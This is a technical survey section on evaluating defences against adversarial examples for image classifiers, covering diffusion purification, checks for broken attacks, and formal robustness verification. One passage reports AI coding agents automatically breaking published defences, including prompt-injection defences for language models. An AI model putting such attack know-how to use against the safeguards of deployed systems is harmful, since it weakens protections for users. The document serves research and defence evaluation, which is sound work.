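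This score-matching attack may not work against a detector attached to an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to make one image produce another's scores in such a model. Tramèr and colleagues leave this combination as an open exercise. If score matching fails there, that is little evidence of robustness, and the evaluator should try a loss that includes the detection statistic.

### Purification by diffusion models

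Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. A purification defence adds some noise to the incoming image to try to mask the attacker's changes, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. The computation is long and involves randomness at every step, and evaluations have mishandled both the length and the randomness.

DiffPure is the best-known example. Its developers originally reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares this figure with later, lower estimates. Computing DiffPure's exact gradient means keeping every intermediate result in memory, so its developers used an approximation. Later attackers either used a better approximation or saved memory by recomputing intermediate results when needed. *ADBM* (2024) criticises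 the first group for still lacking the full gradient and the second for using too few steps or random samples. With the full gradient and more samples, the estimated accuracy was 45.83%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the programs that were supposed to compute the exact gradient. In some, rounding could make the time steps used in the gradient computation differ slightly from those used in the forward pass through the diffusion model. Others ignored part of the input's effect on the output. Many averaged too few random draws because the standard attack software processed them one at a time. Kassis and colleagues process them in parallel and use up to 128 per step.

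They also object that most earlier studies purified the final attacked image only once before checking the answer. Suppose an attacked image fools the system in 30% of purifications. With a single check, it would be counted as robust 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer* (2024) and proposed counting an attack as successful if any of several purifications, typically ten, leads to a wrong answer. Using this kind of scoring and corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured robustness below 17.19%.

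The rest of the drop, from 45.83% to that figure, cannot be attributed to better gradients alone, because the two results use different rules for success. The any-of-ten rule is also strict on the defence. If an untouched photograph is misclassified after 2% of purifications, it has an 18% chance of at least one error in ten. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes such errors on images that the system otherwise classifies correctly. An evaluator who uses this rule should therefore apply it to untouched images as well and report both numbers. When Athalye and colleagues tested random resizing, they counted an attack as successful only if all ten trials produced errors.

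Researchers also disagree about how to attack the randomness. Wang and colleagues argue that EOT can mislead an attacker. If half of the purifications would fail with a brighter pixel and half with a darker one, the average gradient is close to zero. Their attack, DiffHammer, therefore concentrates on the purifications that look vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues report that such refinements make the attack weaker than ordinary gradient steps with a correct gradient, and they found a gradient error in DiffHammer's code. They argue that an accurate gradient steers the diffusion model into producing adversarial images, so the attacker does not need to work around the model.

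Kassis and colleagues found that purification keeps some robustness to norm-bounded attacks when the defender classifies several purified copies of an input and takes a majority vote. They defeated this voting version with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels. That attack does not stay inside a norm ball, as *TARO* (2026) notes, so it does not refute a claim of robustness inside the ball.

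BPDA worked well on earlier defences but is a poor test of diffusion purifiers. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, so treating them as if they did nothing is a fair approximation. Diffusion models considerably alter even images that haven't been attacked. If BPDA fails against a diffusion purifier, that mostly shows that the approximation was bad.

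Newer purifiers create new ways for an attack to miscalculate the gradient. TARO cleans each image by running a small optimisation, so a correct attack has to follow the gradient through that optimisation too. With the default setting of a common software function, the attack still runs but uses an incomplete gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute exact gradients through long random purifications without storing the whole computation.

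### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each of the thirteen defences they studied needed its own analysis. That conclusion is now too strong, since AI agents can read code, write an attack, run it and revise it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on published image defences. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the defences in their original research code, and 87% of a second group that teachers had rewritten as exercises. Among single models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and 79%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% and 75%. The two models were almost equal on the exercises but not on the research code, so an agent's success on clean teaching code is a poor guide to its success on a real defence. Both models are now old, and these rates show what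 agents could do in 2025.

The preprint of the same work, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), tests agents on 51 real implementations and 24 exercises and shows where they got stuck. An agent received the code, a radius and 1,000 images, and a defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its normal value. That threshold is lenient, so a stronger attack may reduce a "broken" defence's accuracy further. The agent worked in four stages, and the numbers below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the real implementations.

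| Stage | Implementations that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, which is ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Most of the other failures came from gradient masking. In one case the agent wrote a substitute for a step with no derivative, but the substitute returned the sum of the pixels, so its gradient gave the attack no useful direction. When an attack ran but followed an unhelpful gradient, the agent never found the right fix.

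The fees for running the agents were between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, or at most about $280 for all 75. At that price, a developer can try an automated attack before publishing, and a reviewer can try one on a submitted paper. In work on language models, agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones. *Claudini* proposes such a search as the minimum for evaluating a defence. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants that read the code of three published defences against prompt injection raised attack success by up to 50 to 60%.

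Agents save expert labour, but they do not make the attack cheaper to run. The successful attack on a diffusion purifier in *Keep It Real* took two days on two A100 graphics processors, even though the purifier used only nine diffusion steps. If a processor costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $190, roughly fifty times the highest agent fee. For defences like these, computing time will limit the evaluation even when an agent writes the attack. If the agent fails, the developer still has to find out whether the defence stopped it or the agent made a mistake.

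## Check that the attacks were working

An attack may fail on an image because the model is robust there, or because the attack has a bug, stops too early or follows useless gradients. The measured accuracy is the same either way. An evaluator can often tell the difference by giving the attacker more steps, a larger radius or more knowledge, and checking that the attack does no worse. An attacker with 100 steps can always stop after one, so if the 100-step attack breaks fewer images than a one-step attack, something is wrong with the search.

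### Seven tests

Athalye and colleagues published five warning signs of masked gradients in 2018. A year later, Carlini and colleagues added further tests, including doubling the number of attack steps and removing the defence. The checks below are listed roughly from least work to most.

1. An attack with many steps should break at least as many images as an attack with one. If it breaks fewer, the search is probably stuck or overshooting. The evaluator should plot the loss at each step for a few images. It should mostly rise, and if it jumps about, a smaller step may help.

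2. A larger radius should never lower the attack's success, because every ball contains the smaller balls around the same image. The evaluator runs the attack at several radii and plots accuracy against radius. If the curve rises anywhere, the attack is at fault, often because someone tuned its settings for one radius. A larger ball needs more steps or bigger ones. The evaluator can also start the search from the best image found at the smaller radius.

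3. With no limit on the change, the attack should succeed on every image, since it could simply swap in a picture of another class. If some images survive, the radius was not what stopped the attack. The evaluator should check whether the gradient is zero on those images and try a different loss.

4. Doubling the number of steps should change almost nothing. If accuracy drops, the evaluator keeps doubling until it stops dropping. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks usually settle within 1,000 steps, according to Carlini and colleagues, but some cases have needed a million.

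5. A white-box attack should break every image that a black-box attack breaks, because a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack. A violation usually means that the gradients are masked, and the remedies are BPDA, averaging or a new loss. The evaluator should look for what the affected images have in common.

6. Random search inside the ball should find no adversarial example that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 points per image, and Carlini and colleagues suggest checking about a hundred images. If adversarial examples fill one part in 100,000 of the ball, that many points have a 63% chance of hitting one. A gradient attack that misses such an easy target needs the same repairs as one that loses to a black-box attack.

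7. The attack should break the model once the defence is removed. Developers often add other parts along with the defence, for example to win back accuracy, and these should stay in. If the model still resists, one of those parts is probably blocking the attack. With a randomised defence, the evaluator first fixes the random numbers to a single draw. An attack that fails even then needs repair before the randomness goes back in.

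An attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example, such as Carlini and Wagner's, gives the whole accuracy curve in one run, because the evaluator only has to sort the distances the attack found. With PGD, the evaluator can avoid some runs by doing a binary search over the radius for each image.

On k-winners-take-all, the gradient-free Square Attack beat all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, a sign of masked gradients. RobustBench now flags models that show this pattern, as Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). If a gradient-free attack does worse than the gradient attacks, the result is less informative when the defence is randomised, because gradient-free attacks do badly against random outputs. Some defences also round or hide the scores that these attacks rely on, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one attack that uses only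 the predicted class.

Successful attacks need checking too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version of its results. The earlier attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after ten stages a change could be ten times the limit. One of the defence's developers found the bug. The corrected attack saves its final images, and a separate script tests them against the original defence and data.

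### A results table with two faults

Suppose a developer trains a CIFAR-10 classifier to keep the scores of different classes far apart, and claims 52% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The table gives invented results for 1,000 test images. The last column gives the number of images on which each attack succeeded but 100-step PGD failed.

| Attack | Radius | Still correct | Missed by 100-step PGD |
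|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 880 | – |
| One step | 8/255 | 610 | 0 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 4/255 | 690 | 0 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 520 | 0 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16/255 | 230 | – |
| PGD, 50 steps | No limit | 0 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 470 | – |
| Square Attack | 8/255 | 560 | 80 |
| Random search, 100,000 points | 8/255 | 850 | 0 |
| PGD, 50 steps, on the same network trained normally | 8/255 | 0 | – |

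Most of these results are what we would expect if the attacks were working. The 50-step attack is stronger than the one-step attack, accuracy falls steadily as the radius grows, random search finds no new adversarial examples, and PGD breaks the normally trained network completely. But doubling the steps from 50 to 100 broke another 50 images, so the attack behind the 52% claim had not converged.

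Square Attack leaves 560 images correctly classified, compared with PGD's 470, but it breaks 80 of the images that survive PGD. Only 390 images survive both attacks, so the claim of 52% is already false.

The evaluator first increases the number of steps because that is easy. PGD leaves 455 images unbroken after 200 steps and 450 after both 400 and 800. Square Attack breaks 75 of these 450, so a lack of steps can't be the whole explanation. All 75 images have a margin above 150, where the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack with no limit on the change didn't reveal this problem because its random starting points were far from the photographs, in places where the margins were small.

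The evaluator then uses PGD to minimise the margin directly. After 400 steps, the model still classifies 340 images correctly, and neither more steps nor Square Attack reduces that number. Accuracy under attack is 34%, 18 percentage points below the claim.

### SABRE

A leading security conference accepted SABRE, a defence that filters its inputs before classifying them, in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that the SABRE paper reported about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, which is impossible because a perturbation of that size can turn every image uniform grey. On a set of spoken commands, SABRE's reported accuracy rose from 83.57% with no attack to 91.21% under a one-step attack and 95.68% under twenty-step PGD.

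The cause was a misused BPDA wrapper. SABRE's filter already had a useful gradient, and the evaluation code replaced it with a much poorer approximation. After Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 fell below 5%, and it fell to 0% with 100 attack steps instead of 7. CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

The developers replied that their filter has a stronger effect on noisier inputs. This may well explain why accuracy rose under attack, but those accuracy figures still can't measure robustness, since robust accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy. They accepted the theory about the radius of 0.5 but answered that no attack method is guaranteed to find the grey image, which amounts to agreeing that the attack was too weak to support the claim.

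They also released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini attacked each one. In the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini made PGD step in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 4%.

### Plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it

The seven tests look for signs of trouble in results that the evaluator can't check directly. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose giving the attack a problem with a known answer. They build a near-copy of the defended model that is certain to have an adversarial example, and run the original attack on it. For a classifier whose last layer computes weighted sums, as most do, the procedure is:

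1. Take a test image and draw 999 random points inside its norm ball. Draw one more point at a corner of the ball, where every pixel value has moved by the full radius.
2. Run all of these images through the defended network, stopping before the last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It must answer "0" for the original image and the 999 inner points, and "1" for the corner point. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
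4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover about the same range as the old ones, because some attacks fail when scores are very large or very small.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, and record whether it finds any point in the ball that gets the answer "1".

The corner point guarantees that such a point exists. Only the last layer has changed, so whatever hindered the attack on the real model will probably hinder it here too. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this for 512 CIFAR-10 images per defence. They call the attack's success rate the test score, and an attack needs 0.95 to pass.

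The score means little if the planted example is easy to hit, so they also try 400 random points on each image. The attack should do much better than this random search. An evaluator can make the test harder by using more inner points or by moving the boundary between the two answers closer to the corner. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If no setting allows that, the attack has failed the test.

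Making the planted examples harder to find can separate good attacks from bad ones. One defence had kept 32.32% accuracy under its developers' PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the difficulty increased, the scores of both PGD attacks on the planted examples dropped, while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

If a defense uses a detector, the test needs two versions. In the first, the planted example must get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because a detector built for the real task may reject almost nothing in the test task. The second version therefore reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find an image that the detector would normally reject.

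Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. Stronger attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences, so the test would have caught most of these bad evaluations before publication. Because all thirteen evaluations were bad, the result can't be used to estimate how common bad evaluations are.

Two of the defences had not been broken before. On one, the original attack had a test score of 0.04, meaning it found the planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found that one type of layer kept updating its statistics, which changed the model while the attack was running. Freezing those layers and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence had a detector that the original attack did not target, and that attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of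 the test. An attack on the classifier and detector together scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two flawed evaluations passed the test for different reasons. In one, the developers used a sound attack but gave it the model's predicted class instead of the true one, so when the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test could not reveal this because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly. For the other defence, the test was too easy, since random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make it harder.

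An attack can also fail the test and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks failed it but broke the defences they targeted, though they probably missed some adversarial examples.

Zhang and colleagues used the test on a defence that combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. The original evaluation used AutoAttack, which found the planted example in only 60% of cases and left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. Zhang and colleagues then attacked a version of the model that averaged the layers' predictions, and transferred the resulting images to the real defence. This reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the defence's randomness, using more steps and changing the loss reduced it to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 test images, with a standard deviation of about two points between runs.

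### Six indicators of attack failure

An evaluator cannot tell from a low score on the planted test what to repair. Pintor and colleagues wrote six automatic checks, each for one kind of failure with its own remedy.

| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it | BPDA, or fix the numerical problem |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over nearby points or random draws |
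| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns another image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | In the last ten steps, the best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total range | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the defended one | A better substitute or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

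Before running the attack, the evaluator checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images, because either problem would make a full run pointless. After the run, the evaluator checks its record for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these problems appears and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it again with no limit on how much it can change the image.

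Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks. The code returned the last image on the path even if an earlier one had fooled the model. For the k-winners-take-all defence, this happened on 23% of the test images. Just returning the best image instead would have lowered the measured accuracy from 67% to about 44%.

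Errors in shared software can affect many evaluations at once. In 2019, DEEPSEC offered a common platform for comparing attacks and defences. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, found that its incorrect implementations made the attacks appear much weaker than they were. DEEPSEC also tested each defence with adversarial examples made for undefended models.

Pintor and colleagues re-ran the evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, and at least one indicator of attack failure fired for every defence. The defences' accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and at most 9% under the corrected ones. The accuracy of one ensemble of networks fell from 48% to 0% when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. No indicator fired for two models with sound evaluations, an undefended network with 0% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one with 48%.

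The 9% was for k-winners-take-all, and two indicators still signalled a problem with the attack after the repairs. The warning was justified, because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly 0% with an attack that used ten times as many points in its average.

The indicators were less clear for six recent robust models, five of them from RobustBench. Auto-PGD with no limit on the change failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong because they did not find a better attack on any of the six models. A search that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255 of it. The result is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the reported accuracies are wrong.

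### What passing every test leaves open

Most of these tests compare attacks with one another, so they can't reveal adversarial examples that every attack misses. Suppose adversarial examples fill one part in 10^12 of the ball and the gradients lead away from them. PGD will fail however many steps it takes, black-box attacks may fail too, and random search will almost certainly miss them. An attack with no limit on the size of the change will still succeed, because it can leave the ball. Planting an adversarial example doesn't rule out this problem either, since an attack that finds the planted example may still miss the ones that were already there.

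Carlini and colleagues say that some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy everything on their checklist, and that some completely ineffective ones probably do. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that such tests mostly give yes-or-no answers, so they don't show how badly a model's gradients are masked.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a real counterexample. Parametric noise injection is a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported none of the five warning signs from 2018. Popovic and colleagues tested it on a hundred ImageNet classes, with five random restarts per attack. The table gives accuracy for the version that adds noise to the network's weights, with one learned noise level per layer.

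| Radius | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Against ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add 5 to 10 percentage points of robustness. Once the attack averaged its gradients over the noise, the network with noise did worse than the one without. The same happened with every other version of the defence that Popovic and colleagues tried. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the list of tests, but accept that it may not catch every case.

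## How a verifier proves robustness inside a norm ball

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds for every input in the ball. If this bound is above zero, the model answers correctly on all of those inputs. If it is zero or less, the verifier has not yet proved whether the model is robust, because the true minimum margin may still be above zero.

Such a bound is possible because most networks consist of simple parts. Each layer computes weighted sums and usually passes them through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is inactive when its input is negative, and it then outputs zero. Otherwise it is active and outputs its input unchanged. If we knew which ReLUs were active, the network would reduce to one weighted sum of the pixel values, and its minimum over a box would be easy to find. The problem is hard because some ReLUs are active in one part of the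 ball and inactive in another.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a model with two inputs and the margin

m(x) = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5, so the margin is 1 and the answer is right. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a square around this point. At ε = 0.4, x₁ ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9.

The cheapest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity:

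- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3, so h₁ lies between 0.7 and 2.3.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.3.
- The margin is therefore at least 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6.

This bound doesn't prove robustness. It is too low because h₁ reaches 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.6, and h₂ reaches 1.3 only when x₁ is 1.4. No input produces both values, but interval arithmetic doesn't track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₁. For any radius ε up to 0.75, the interval bound on this network is 1 − 4ε, so it proves robustness only below ε = 0.25.

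Tjeng and colleagues note that intervals are exact for the sums in a network's first layer, because each pixel can vary independently of the others. They start to lose precision in the next layer, and the loss usually grows with depth. Intervals are still useful because calculating them takes about as much computation as running the model twice.

### Replacing the ReLU with straight lines

The intervals show which ReLUs can switch between active and inactive inside the ball. The input to h₁ is always positive, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ throughout the ball. Tjeng and colleagues call such a unit stably active. The input to h₂ can have either sign, so h₂ is unstable.

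For an unstable ReLU with an input z between l and u, draw a straight line from zero output at l to output u at u. The ReLU never rises above this line:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

It also never falls below 0 or below z. These three limits form a triangle around the ReLU's bent graph, and a linear relaxation allows any output in the triangle. At ε = 0.4, l is −0.3 and u is 1.3, so

h₂ ≤ 1.3(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3)/1.6 = 0.8125(x₁ − x₂) + 0.24375.

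Subtracting this from h₁ = x₁ + x₂ gives

m ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375.

Both weights are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at the corner where x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1. There it equals 0.1125 + 0.18125 − 0.24375 = 0.05. The bound is above zero, so the model is locally robust at this radius. The intervals failed to prove this because they dropped the dependence on x₁, which this calculation keeps until the end.

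Now let ε = 0.45. The input to h₁ lies between 0.6 and 2.4 and is still always positive. The input to h₂ lies between −0.4 and 1.4, and the line becomes

h₂ ≤ 1.4(x₁ − x₂ + 0.4)/1.8 = 0.7778(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3111.

The margin is then at least 0.2222x₁ + 1.7778x₂ − 0.3111. At the corner (0.55, 0.05) this is 0.1222 + 0.0889 − 0.3111 = −0.1, so this bound doesn't prove robustness. But the real network's margin at that corner is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so it classifies the point correctly. The relaxation allowed h₂ to be 0.7 there, when it is actually 0.5.

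A verifier can give all these inequalities to a linear programming solver, which finds the lowest margin they allow, but this is often too slow on a large network. Linear bound propagation instead does what we have just done by hand. It works backwards from the margin to the input and replaces each unstable ReLU with a line above it if the ReLU lowers the margin, or a line below it if the ReLU raises the margin.

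The lower line can be any αz with α between 0 and 1, since all of these lines stay below the ReLU and so give valid bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. If the ascent finds poor slopes, the bound is weaker but still valid, whereas a poor PGD search can miss adversarial examples.

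### Branch and bound

The relaxation failed at ε = 0.45 because it didn't know whether h₂ was active. The verifier can treat the two possibilities separately:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.05, the margin is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0, and the margin is x₁ + x₂. Since x₁ is at least 0.55 and x₂ is at least as large, the margin is at least 1.1.

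Every input in the ball falls into one of these cases, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere, and the model is robust. The bound is exact, because the real network has a margin of 0.1 at (0.55, 0.05). At ε = 0.4, the same steps give 0.2 and 1.2, so the exact minimum is 0.2.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.4 | At ε = 0.45 | Proves robustness below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
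| Linear relaxation | 1.25 − 3ε | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.417 |
| Splitting h₂ | 1 − 2ε | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The formula for the relaxation holds for ε ≥ 0.25. For smaller ε, both ReLUs are stable, so the relaxation is exact. The true robustness limit is ε = 0.5. At that radius the ball includes (1, 0), where the margin is 1 − 1 = 0, and any larger ball includes inputs with a negative x₂ and a negative margin.

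With many unstable ReLUs, a verifier repeats this in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation. If it is above zero, this case is proved.
2. Otherwise, run the real network at the point where the relaxed margin was lowest. If the answer is wrong there, the verifier has found an adversarial example and can stop.
3. If the answer is right, choose an unstable ReLU and split the case in two, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. Return to step 1 for each.

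The procedure ends because each split removes one unstable ReLU, and the relaxation is exact once none remain. With k unstable ReLUs there can be 2^k cases, or about a million for k = 20. Usually the verifier checks far fewer, because it doesn't split a case that passes step 1. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of using the conditions from earlier splits, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, to tighten the bounds without a linear programming solver. This lets a graphics processor work on many cases at once.

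A verifier can also split the inputs. At ε = 0.45, it can cut the range of x₂ at 0.5. In the lower half, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.05, so h₂ is always active and the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. In the upper half, the relaxation gives a bound of about 0.73. Splitting inputs works well for networks with a handful of them. On a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of every pixel value once would produce 2^3072 boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split ReLUs instead.

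### Exact encodings for general solvers

A developer can use an existing solver instead of writing a special search. Given a description of the network and the ball, the solver checks whether the ball contains an input with a margin of zero or less. If it finds one, the model isn't robust inside the ball. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the model is.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine logical choices with arithmetic. The obvious encoding turns each ReLU into a choice between active and inactive. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of these choices. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, observed that solvers given this encoding ran into exponential growth and could handle only very small networks.

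Reluplex delays the choices by representing each ReLU with two variables, one for its input and one for its output. At first, the output variable may differ from what the ReLU would give for that input. If the current solution has z = 0.5 for the input to h₂ and 0.7 for the output, Reluplex changes one of the two so that they match, then repairs any equations and limits this change has broken. It makes these changes with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when these repairs don't settle the question. Katz and colleagues found that the search could often ignore many of the ReLUs.

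The other common encoding is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a switch a, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. With input z between l and u, and output y, the conditions are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

For h₂ at ε = 0.45, l is −0.4 and u is 1.4. Setting a = 1 gives y ≥ z and y ≤ z, so y = z. Setting a = 0 gives y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

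If the switch a may take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities give the triangle relaxation. At z = 0.5, they become y ≤ 1.4a and y ≤ 0.9 − 0.4a, so y can reach 0.7, at a = 0.5, which is the impossible value that spoiled the bound at the corner (0.55, 0.05). A mixed-integer solver typically starts with this relaxation and then forces switches to 0 or 1, so it also uses branch and bound.

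*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, presents the mixed-integer encoding as a solution to earlier encodings having too many branches. The encoding is more compact, but the solver may still have to try both values of every switch. Katz and colleagues report similar exponential growth with this kind of encoding. Much of the later improvement came from better bounds on each ReLU's input.

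On an MNIST network at radius 0.1, the verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues took an average of 3.5 seconds per image when it calculated the ranges of the ReLU inputs from the ball around the image. When it calculated them from all valid images, it took 58 seconds, and the average number of cases rose from 2 to 650. Wider ranges leave more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU needs a switch.

The verifier also saves time by bounding each unit with intervals first and solving a linear program only for units whose sign is still unclear. With these improvements, it handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. It was also 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that flips an answer.

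### Soundness and completeness

All of these methods are sound, apart from programming and rounding errors, because their bounds never exceed the true minimum. Intervals and a single linear relaxation are incomplete. The two-input model is robust at ε = 0.45, but neither method could prove it, however long it ran. Branch and bound on the ReLUs, Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding are complete for ReLU networks, so they settle every case if given enough time. Under a time limit, even a complete verifier leaves some inputs undecided, as Tjeng and colleagues note.

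Samples can't replace the lower bound in a sound verifier. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, estimates a network's output range by sampling inputs and searching near the most extreme results. If no output in the estimated range breaks the property, SobolBox reports the property as proved. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound", because the real range may be wider than the estimate.

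### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a norm ball contains an adversarial example is an NP-complete problem. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. No fast method is known for any NP-complete problem.

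The obvious evidence for a "yes" is the adversarial example itself, since anyone can run the network on it. Katz and colleagues argued this way. But Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the input might need enormously many digits to write down. They instead use a list of which ReLUs are active as evidence. Fixing these leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Their proof also implies that if an adversarial example exists, there is one with a reasonable number of digits.

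To show that the problem is hard, Sälzer and Lange use 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is something like "A or B or not C". They turn any such list into a network with one hidden layer. Their construction can be rewritten as a margin. For n variables, let

m(x) = n/2 − Σ|xᵢ − ½| + Σ ReLU(1 − s),

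where the last sum has one term for each clause, and s adds up the clause's three parts, with xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. The absolute value is itself a sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½).

In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every xᵢ is 0.5, each xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The part n/2 − Σ|xᵢ − ½| is zero if every xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The clause terms are never negative, and when every xᵢ is 0 or 1, they are all zero only if every clause is true. For the single clause "A or B or not C", the input (1, 0, 1) makes the clause true and gives a margin of 0, while (0, 0, 1) makes it false and gives a margin of 1.

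The margin therefore reaches zero somewhere in the ball exactly when some assignment makes every clause true, so a fast, exact test of local robustness would also solve 3SAT quickly. Katz and colleagues had used the same idea, but their method for forcing inputs to be near 0 or 1 also allowed values in between. Sälzer and Lange corrected this error.

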